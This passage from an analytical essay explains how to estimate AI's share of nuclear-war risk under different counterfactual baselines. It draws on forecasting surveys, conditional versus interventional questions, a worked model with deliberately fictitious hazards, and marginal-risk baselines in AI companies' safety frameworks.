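Participants in the first survey also considered a future in which, by 2030, most members of an expert panel would agree that better detection had made the Chinese, Russian or American missile submarine fleet significantly less reliable for retaliation. This assumption did not change the median forecast of a catastrophe.

The result is some evidence against the view that tracking submarines accounts for a large part of the risk, but there are several reasons not to conclude that its share is zero. Many participants expected the risk to change, although they disagreed about the direction. Suppose ten forecasters start from the same probability, and six leave it unchanged, three double it and one halves it. The median forecast stays the same, but the average rises by 25%.

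The question also covers detection by any means, with or without AI. It would not count a case where a navy had paid for improvements that kept its submarines hidden, though a race between detection and concealment could make relations worse. A country whose submarines are exposed may still have missiles in silos and on mobile launchers. An analyst might reasonably lower her estimate for AI tracking after reading this result, especially for the United States and Russia.

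### What other surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute had already run an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts, debated them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median nuclear expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 3.4%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1.8%. Participants listed the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk among their uncertainties, but the organisers didn't ask them to estimate it. Even if they had, debate might not have produced an agreed figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had changed the other's views much.

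*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) asked professional forecasters for the chance that neural networks would be an essential component of nuclear command systems by 2028. The medians were 20% for the United States and 15% for China. These figures are low partly because the change would count only if it became public by 2038. One forecaster put the chance that China would make the change at 70% but the chance that it would be revealed at only 15%, for a combined chance of about 10%. An analyst who treated the medians as forecasts of military AI use would therefore underestimate it. The project also didn't cover how much such systems would change the risk of war.

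The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a more promising method. In three workshops, 36 experts estimated how likely a crisis in 2029 was to escalate, step by step, from 25 deaths to a nuclear attack on an American state. They all worked from the same sheet of assumptions about the countries' military policies and capabilities. Researchers could repeat the exercise with two sheets that differ only in what AI can do. Comparing the two sets of estimates would show how AI affects escalation once a crisis has begun. Researchers would still need to know how AI affects the number of crises.

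Expert judgements at the workshops also varied widely. The organisers found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", and they recall an even more extreme case from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon within a month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 AI experts that compares two worlds, both with AI. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted. With practical measures against them, the number fell to five. The comparison shows what the experts think those measures could achieve, but it isn't about nuclear war.

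None of these surveys asked how likely nuclear war would be in a world without AI.

### Using the years before modern AI

One shortcut might be to use the risk of nuclear war before deep learning as P₀, because the world then had hardly any advanced AI. That risk can be estimated from expert forecasts made at the time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analyse surveys from 1988 and 1997 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and Williams and colleagues list two others from before 2022. The table shows three of these old forecasts, converted to yearly hazards, alongside the 0.25% from 2024.

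| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Median | Yearly hazard | AI's share with this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% | −172% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% | −780% |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.21% | 16% |

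(Williams and colleagues give the last median as 5% in their text but 6.8% in a table, and the higher figure would make that share negative too.)

Most of the variation has nothing to do with AI. The forecasts are about different events, since a single weapon used in combat would count in the 1997 forecast but not in the 2015 one. Even forecasts of the same event would reflect the worries of their time. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), forecasters responding to the invasion of Ukraine put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year at 0.35%, about the same as their estimate of the yearly risk during the Cold War. Comparing their figure with the one from 2024 would suggest that the world became safer just as language models spread.

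A forecast made before modern AI is also not a forecast for a world without it. Participants in the 2022 tournament finished a month before ChatGPT's release, but their forecasts ran to 2100 and some participants were already thinking about AI, so the forecasts include part of AI's effect.

The other way is to use the historical record itself. The 67 years from 1945 to 2012 passed without a nuclear war. If the yearly probability of one had been p, the chance of such a run would have been about exp(−67 × p). This falls below 5% only when 67 × p is more than about 3, so the record is compatible with any yearly risk from zero to about 4.5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and some participants in the tournament used it. Over twenty years, P₀ could be anything from 0% to 59%. If P₁ is 5%, AI's share could range from 100% to about −1,080%.

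The old hazard would be the wrong baseline even if we knew it exactly, because much more than AI has changed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. The treaty banning American and Russian land-based medium-range missiles ended in 2019. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Relations between the great powers are also much worse than in 2012.

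Suppose the yearly hazard was 0.20% before modern AI and is 0.25% now. Comparing those two figures gives AI a 20% share of today's hazard. But if worse relations and lost treaties had added 0.08 percentage points, the hazard today without AI would be 0.28%, and AI's share would be −12%. If smaller arsenals and other improvements had instead removed 0.05 percentage points, the hazard without AI would be 0.15%, and AI's share would be 40%. To correct the old figure, an analyst has to estimate the effect of all the other changes, which is about as hard as estimating P₀ directly.

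The past is more useful for single steps in a route. False alarms like the one in 1983 are evidence of how often warning systems fail without AI. But the number of close calls depends heavily on what qualifies as one. Williams and colleagues collected several lists of nuclear close calls. The longest has 24 between 1956 and 2016, while a stricter one has only three cases between 1945 and 2017 in which somebody very seriously considered using nuclear weapons. For the yearly hazard to be 0.2%, one in 200 close calls on the long list would have to end in war, or about one in 20 on the short list.

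### "If AI turns out slow" and "if AI were slowed"

Asking forecasters about the future avoids these problems, but the wording can create another. "How likely is nuclear war if AI progress turns out to be slow?" sounds much like "How likely would nuclear war be if governments slowed AI down?" But the answers can have opposite implications, because AI progress may turn out to be slow for reasons that also affect the risk of war.

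Suppose AI develops slowly in 20% of possible futures, and in a quarter of those the cause is a war over Taiwan that has wrecked the supply of chips.

| Future | Chance | Risk of nuclear war | Contribution to the overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is slow because a war over Taiwan wrecked chip supply | 5% | 15% | 0.75 points |
| AI is slow for other reasons | 15% | 3% | 0.45 points |
| AI is fast | 80% | 4.75% | 3.8 points |
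| All futures | 100% | | 5 points |

Someone who learns that AI has turned out slow knows only that her world is in one of the first two rows. There is a 25% chance that it is in the first, so the risk is 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 3%, which is 6%. If she uses this as the baseline, AI's share is (5% − 6%) / 5%, or −20%, which would make it look as though fast AI lowers the risk.

Suppose that governments slow AI down in every future, without changing the chance of the war over Taiwan. The war still happens in 5% of futures, where the risk is 15%. In the other 95%, we assume that the risk is 3%, as in the second row. The overall risk is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 3%, which is 3.6%, and the share is 28%. The same beliefs give −20% or 28%, depending on how someone reads the question, and only the 28% is relevant to a government deciding whether to slow AI down.

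The two quantities differ because slow AI is evidence of a war over Taiwan, whereas a decision to slow AI is not. Learning that AI is slow raises the probability of that war from 5% to 25%. In Judea Pearl's notation, the first quantity is P(war | slow) and the second is P(war | do(slow)), where "do" means that somebody makes AI slow instead of finding out that it is.

Confusing the two can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Imagine that AI has no effect on nuclear risk, but that hostility between the great powers both speeds up AI and makes war more likely. Half of all futures are hostile, with a risk of 8%, and half are calm, with a risk of 2%, so the overall risk is 5%. AI is slow in a tenth of the hostile futures and half of the calm ones. Five out of every six slow futures are therefore calm, and the risk if AI turns out slow is 3%. An analyst who compared that 3% with the overall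 5% would wrongly attribute 40% of the risk to AI.

The conditional question still has some uses. An intelligence agency that notices AI progress slowing may want to know whether to worry more or less about war, and it needs the 6% estimate for that. Conditional forecasts are also easier to score, because researchers can check them if the condition comes true.

Specifying a policy doesn't remove the problem completely. If forecasters hear that Washington and Beijing have agreed to slow AI down, they may infer that the two governments get on better than expected, and lower their forecasts of nuclear war for that reason. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants to count only what the policy causes, but it is hard to know how well people follow that instruction. Researchers could check by asking half the participants the conditional question and the other half the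 policy question. If both groups gave the same answers, they had probably overlooked the difference between the questions.

Forecasters should still include the effects that the slowdown itself would have on the risk. If slower AI made Taiwan's chip factories less valuable, and this raised the chance of the war there from 5% to 6%, the overall risk would be 3.72% and the share about 26%.

### A model question

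The following question asks about a worldwide five-year delay. It uses the same outcome and end date as the 2024 survey, so researchers can compare the two sets of answers for the actual world.

> Two worlds are identical until 1 January 2027. **World A** is the actual world, where governments, companies and armed forces do whatever you expect them to do. In **World B**, every AI system more capable than those of December 2026 arrives five years later than in World A. This applies to civilian and military systems in all countries. Everyone can keep using existing systems, and armed forces can adopt more of them. Governments cause the delay through an agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that nobody breaks. The agreement is not a sign that relations between countries are better than you thought, or that a war or an economic crisis has already slowed AI. Arsenals, treaties, alliances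 and disputes are the same in both worlds on the start date. Your estimates should include every change the delay itself would cause, including changes in diplomacy, in military spending and in what armed forces use instead of the missing systems. For each world, what is the probability that one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2044? Please give both probabilities to two significant figures, for example 0.42% or 4.2%.

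Respondents are asked for two significant figures because the differences may be small. A superforecaster who thinks the delay would lower the risk from 1.2% to 0.9% might otherwise write 1% for both, and her estimate of AI's share of the risk would be 0% instead of 25%.

Other baselines need only a few changes. For a world without military AI, the description of World B would specify which armed forces and intelligence services give up which systems, and whether they may still use general-purpose chatbots. For a world without advanced AI, the two worlds would diverge in 2012, and a limit on how far neural networks can improve would replace the agreement in World B. That version must also specify that neither world has had a nuclear war before 2027. Otherwise the forecasters would be adding up the risk over 18 years in one world and 33 in the other.

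Nobody can check the answers for World B. Williams and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with questions about 2045, and researchers could adapt their solution by rewarding participants for predicting what the median expert will say about each world. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it also rewards them for sharing a common mistake. It would help to add a few questions that can be checked later, such as whether a nuclear power will publicly confirm by 2030 that AI has raised a false alarm in one of its warning centres. Analysts could then give more weight to estimates from participants who answered those questions correctly.

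## A worked estimate under every baseline

An analyst with a single set of beliefs about nuclear war can truthfully report that AI accounts for 4%, 12%, 28% or 44% of the risk, depending on the baseline. The small model below produces all four figures. Its numbers are fictitious, and only the arithmetic applies to a real estimate.

### Four routes, with and without AI

The model starts in January 2027 and gives each route to nuclear war a constant hazard, measured in units of one chance in 10,000 per year. In the world without advanced AI, deep learning stalled in 2012. Both that world and the world with advanced AI have reached 2027 without a nuclear war.

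| Route | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| False warning or intelligence | 4 | 5 |
| Escalating conventional war | 8 | 11 |
| Threats to retaliatory forces | 2 | 5 |
| Rivalry over AI itself | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 25 |

In the first row, military AI adds 2 units because some tools report attacks that aren't happening or misread intelligence. AI also improves sensing, which removes 1 unit by exposing false alarms. The net effect is an increase from 4 to 5.

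A total of 25 units is a hazard of 0.25% per year. Over twenty years, the probability of nuclear war is 1 − exp(−0.0025 × 20), or about 4.9%. This is close to the experts' median of 5% in the survey by Williams and colleagues, but the match is deliberate, so it is not evidence for the individual rows. Dividing every hazard by five would roughly match the superforecasters' 1% without changing any share of the hazard.

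### The share under each baseline

A world with no advanced AI has a hazard of 14 units, so AI adds 11 of the 25 units, or 44%. Using the twenty-year probabilities, 4.9% with AI and 2.8% without it, the share is 43%. More than a third of the 11 units come from rivalry over AI, the row for which a real analyst would have the least evidence.

The other baselines are changes that begin today, so they give avoidable shares. To keep the calculation short, the model assumes that AI's effects end as soon as the AI is gone. In reality some effects would persist, so these shares would be smaller.

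A ten-year delay removes AI's 11 units a year for ten years, or 110 units in total. The actual world accumulates 25 × 20 = 500 units over twenty years, so the share is 22%. Over forty years it accumulates 1,000 units, and the same 110 units are 11% of the total. Both figures depend on all 11 units coming from systems not yet in service. If 4 of them came from tools already in use, the delay would remove only 70 units, or 14% over twenty years.

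If armed forces give up AI, the first three rows return to 4, 8 and 2, but rivalry stays at 4. The total falls from 25 to 18, so the share is 7/25, or 28%. If the ban also made governments half as likely to fight over each other's AI, rivalry would fall to 2 and the share would rise to 36%. The share is 28% only if civilian AI contributes nothing to the first three rows. If videos forged with civilian tools accounted for 1 of the 3 units that AI adds to conventional war, the share would be 24% instead of 28%.

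Excluding AI from nuclear command and warning systems alone changes only the first row. It removes the 2 added units of danger and the 1 unit of protection, so the row falls from 5 to 4 and the share is 4%. This figure is generous because it assumes that all the AI in that row is in command and warning systems, and the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 was not. If analysts' chatbots caused 1 of the 2 added units, the exclusion would remove 1 unit of danger and 1 unit of protection, and the share would be zero.

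Finally, suppose that no AI system can track retaliatory forces or hack into them. The third row falls from 5 to 2, so AI's share of the risk is 12%. If armed forces restored 1 unit of the danger with other tools, the share would be 8%.

| Comparison world | Hazard in units | AI's share of the hazard | Probability of war over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 25 | | 4.9% |
| No advanced AI | 14 | 44% | 2.8% |
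| Ten-year delay | 14, then 25 | 22% | 3.8% |
| No military AI | 18 | 28% | 3.5% |
| No military AI, and half the rivalry | 16 | 36% | 3.1% |
| No AI in command and warning systems | 24 | 4% | 4.7% |
| No AI tracking or hacking of retaliatory forces | 22 | 12% | 4.3% |
| The same, with other tools restoring 1 unit | 23 | 8% | 4.5% |

The horizon affects which policy looks best. The delay removes 44% of the hazard over ten years but 11% over forty, while the ban on military AI removes 28% over both. The two policies are equal at about 16 years, so two ministers who agree on every row of the model will rank them differently if one compares them over ten years and the other over a generation.

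### When better sensing outweighs the false alarms

Suppose that better sensing removes 3 units instead of 1. The first row in the actual world is then 4 + 2 − 3 = 3, and the total is 23. Excluding AI from command and warning systems returns the row to 4 and raises the total to 24. The share is (23 − 24)/23, or about −4%, so the exclusion makes nuclear war slightly more likely.

AI's share of the risk falls only from 44% to 39% when the baseline is a world with no advanced AI, and from 28% to 22% when the baseline is a world without military AI. Someone who saw just these two modest changes might not suspect that a ban on AI in warning centres had become harmful.

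The sign changes when sensing removes 2 units, the amount that false reports add. An analyst who thinks 1 unit and 3 units are equally likely will expect a total of 24 with or without the exclusion, so her estimated share is zero. The exclusion still matters, because it will either lower or raise the hazard by 1 unit. A government in this position has good reason to test its sensing tools thoroughly before it signs anything. A ban limited to the tools that produce false reports would remove 2 of the 23 units, or 9%.

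### When AI affects several stages of one route

The model adds the four routes together, but the steps within a route multiply. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a chain of this kind to study how smaller wars could draw the great powers into fighting each other:

rate of smaller wars × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

Involvement is the chance that great powers back opposing sides, escalation is the chance that this creates serious pressure towards a wider war, and de-escalation is the chance that leaders then calm things down. The chain ends with a war between great powers, so an estimate of nuclear risk also needs the chance that such a war becomes nuclear. With invented numbers, the chain can reproduce the conventional-war row of the model.

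| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| New smaller wars per year | 2 | 2 |
| Great powers back opposing sides | 10% | 11% |
| Their involvement creates pressure to escalate | 20% | 25% |
| Leaders fail to calm the crisis | 10% | 10% |
| The great-power war becomes nuclear | 20% | 20% |
| Result, in units | 8 | 11 |

Now suppose that AI-generated disinformation also makes crises harder to calm, and leaders succeed 85% of the time instead of 90%. Failures rise from 10% to 15%, which multiplies the risk from the whole route by 1.5. The row rises to 16.5 units and the total to 30.5, and AI's share, measured against a world with no advanced AI, rises from 44% to 54%. The disinformation adds 5.5 units to this route, rather than the 4 it would have added if AI had changed nothing else, because AI has already brought more crises to this stage.

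The stages' shares overlap for the same reason. Taken one at a time, undoing AI's effect on involvement would remove 1.5 units, undoing its effect on escalation would remove 3.3, and undoing its effect on de-escalation would remove 5.5. These add up to 10.3 units, but undoing all three effects together would remove only 8.5.

AI could also help at the last stage. Kempkey and colleagues mention better early warning and crisis management tools. If these raised the success rate from 90% to 93%, and involvement and escalation were as in the table, the row would be 7.7 units. This route would then be slightly safer than without AI, even though AI draws great powers into more wars and makes their involvement more dangerous.

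Kempkey and colleagues don't supply numbers for such a calculation. They judge it "somewhat likely" that involvement and escalation will rise in the near term and that de-escalation will get worse, but they stress that they are judging the direction of these changes, not their size. A rise in involvement from 10% to 10.1% would fit their assessment as well as a rise to 30%. Their terms come from a British intelligence scale on which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. In their paper, that is the probability that a rate goes up at all, not the size of the increase. They also say that the overall effect of this route may be small.

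We can't infer the sizes from history either. The Cold War had dozens of proxy wars, and none led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to skilful and sometimes lucky crisis management under constant pressure. As one sign of the pressure, they cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. But we would also expect no superpower war if the pressure had usually been weak. The effect of AI depends heavily on which explanation is right. If leaders were calming 99% of dangerous crises and AI lowers this to 98%, the route becomes twice as dangerous. A drop from 50% to 49% would make it only 2% more dangerous.

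Each percentage in the chain has to apply to the cases that reach that stage. Kempkey and colleagues point out that deniability may lead a government to intervene more deeply but also makes escalation less likely. If AI mainly draws great powers into wars where they can deny involvement, an analyst who raises the involvement rate should also lower the escalation rate.

A single multiplication can't cover every pathway to nuclear war. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against putting every factor into one universal risk equation, because different mechanisms depend on different things. In this estimate, a war over a lead in AI doesn't need a proxy war to start it, so it belongs in a separate row, and reducing the number of proxy wars to zero would leave it in place. The paper adds that blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that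 claiming a fall in overall risk requires checking the alternatives. For instance, if great powers stopped backing opposing sides in smaller wars, they might confront each other more often at sea.

### Reporting the result

The baseline belongs in the same sentence as the share, because other people will quote that sentence alone. "AI accounts for 44% of nuclear war risk" leaves readers to supply their own comparison. A better version for this model is "Compared with a world in which deep learning stalled in 2012, AI accounts for 44% of the yearly hazard of nuclear war, which is 0.25% with AI and 0.14% without it." Including both hazards also lets readers work out the difference in percentage points.

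The absolute risks matter most when the total risk is disputed, as it is between the nuclear experts and the superforecasters, because a government needs to know the risk in percentage points to decide how much money to spend.

A report for several kinds of reader should also give the range across baselines, here from 4% for AI in command and warning systems to 44% for all advanced AI. The shares measure different things, so this range doesn't express uncertainty and would be just as wide if the analyst knew every hazard exactly.

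She should give her uncertainty separately for each baseline. Suppose she thinks rivalry over AI could contribute from 1 to 10 units, which puts the total between 22 and 31. As rivalry's contribution rises, AI's share against a world with no advanced AI rises from 36% to 55%. Its share against a world without military AI falls from 32% to 23%, because the ban removes the same 7 units from a larger total. The highest figures in the two ranges can't both be true, since 55% requires rivalry to contribute 10 units and 32% requires it to contribute 1.

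### Common errors and their signs

People often change the baseline mid-argument. Imagine an official who defends AI in warning centres. She says that it adds little danger, since ordinary computers gave false alarms in 1979 and 1983. She then says that the centres can't do without it, since officers would be blind to incoming missiles. Her first claim compares AI with older software, while her second compares it with nothing at all. In the model, better sensing removes 1 unit of danger compared with the sensors engineers would have built without machine learning. Compared with no sensors, it might remove 10. If the official sets that 10 against the 2 units of danger that AI adds, AI seems to make the centres 8 units safer, but compared with the technology they would otherwise have had, it makes them 1 unit more dangerous. Readers can catch the error by checking whether the same thing replaces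 the AI in each claim.

Another error is to confuse the attributable share of the risk with the avoidable share, for example by expecting a treaty on AI in command and warning systems to prevent 44% of the risk when in the model it prevents 4%. A phrase such as "would prevent" next to a figure whose baseline world diverged from ours in 2012 is a sign of this error.

The same error can lead people to overlook remedies that have nothing to do with AI. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would lower the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster said 15%. In the model, a 25% reduction is about 6 units, nearly as large as the reduction from removing all military AI.

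A policy reduces risk only if it is adopted, so its expected reduction is its effect multiplied by its chance of adoption. The median expert saw a 15% chance that governments would set up the network, which makes the expected reduction roughly 4%. With $500 million to promote it, the median chance rose to 25%, which would make the expected reduction about 6%. These estimates are rough because they combine medians. If a ban on military AI would remove 28% of the hazard but had a 5% chance of adoption, its expected reduction would be 1.4%.

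Adding overlapping shares is an easy mistake to miss because the total can still be below 100%. The shares for no advanced AI, no military AI, no AI tracking or hacking, and no AI in command and warning systems are 44%, 28%, 12% and 4%, which add up to 88%. But the 12% and the 4% are parts of the 28%, which is itself part of the 44%. An analyst can check for overlap by crossing out, in the table of routes, the units that each baseline removes. If she crosses out the same unit twice, she can't add the shares.

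### A reference point that moves

The last common error is to let the comparison world change as AI spreads. This has already caused trouble in the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging such models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to the risk of deliberate misuse already posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and cyberattacks, and found that most studies had not clearly measured this addition. Researchers had disagreed partly because they analysed different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

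*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines the defences without them, shows what risk releasing the weights would add, judges how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states her uncertainties and assumptions. Someone estimating nuclear risk could follow the same steps almost unchanged.

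However, their definition allows two different reference points. Web search as it was before chatbots stays fixed, but closed models improve every few months, so an open model that looked dangerous next to the closed models of 2024 may seem to add no danger beyond those of 2026. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers often don't make clear which they are using. With the second kind, each new model can look safe compared with the previous ones while the total danger becomes unacceptable.

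Some companies use both a fixed baseline and one that depends on competitors. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assesses whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. But it may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must find that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six of which referred in some way to competitors' models. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor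 had caused more deaths.

One reasonable argument for the moving reference point is that a company's strict safeguards may not make the world much safer if an equivalent dangerous model is already free to download. For a decision about a single release, the current world is the right comparison. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues reply that the argument works only if criminals know about the other model and can easily switch to it, and if the two models are not more useful together than either is alone. The argument usually fails for accidents, because more people using unsafe models means more accidents.

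Governments can make the same argument about military AI, but its strength depends on how the AI adds to the risk. The claim that an AI tool in one country's warning centres adds little danger because rival powers already have one is weak, since each centre can raise its own false alarms. If two countries' tools add 1 unit of danger each, the second country to adopt one doubles the added danger.

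With tracking, the argument can be correct for each country but misleading when applied to all of them together, much as two faulty warning systems can each have a share of zero. Suppose AI adds its 3 units to the third row as soon as either of two rivals can track the other's launchers. Neither programme adds anything if the other exists, but together they account for 12% of the hazard. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe a similar legal case, in which a worker has been in five asbestos mines and exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. No single company could have saved him by taking precautions, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

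Drift in the baseline can even make AI's role seem to shrink as it grows. Suppose AI raises the total hazard from 14 units to 25 in eleven yearly steps of 1 unit, and a ministry compares each year with the year before. In the first year it finds that new AI accounts for 1/15 of the hazard, or 7%. In the eleventh it finds 1/25, or 4%. Measured against a fixed world without AI, AI's share rises from 7% to 44% over the same period. Someone who has only the yearly reports can still recover the 44% by multiplying together the share of each year's hazard that is not due to new AI. The product of 14/15, 15/16 and so on up to 24/25 is 14/25, or 56%, which leaves 44% due to AI.

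The usual sign of drift is a reference point without a date, such as "existing tools" or "current practice". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids this in one of its thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold is whether a team with the model could do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and one example given of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic may still argue that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. But it promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, and if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report. A defence ministry could adopt a similar rule, requiring anyone who claims that a new system adds little to also state the total hazard and a share measured against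 a dated baseline.

The estimate can change even if the baseline's date is fixed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison made at a model's release doesn't settle how much harm the model could do later, since users can modify it and remove its protections. Armed forces also find new uses for the tools they have, so an analyst should re-estimate P₁ regularly. P₀ may change too. If an arms control treaty collapses for reasons unrelated to AI, the hazard in the world where deep learning stalled in 2012 might rise from 14 units to 16. The baseline is still the same, and the analyst can compare the new share with the old one as long as she reports both hazards.
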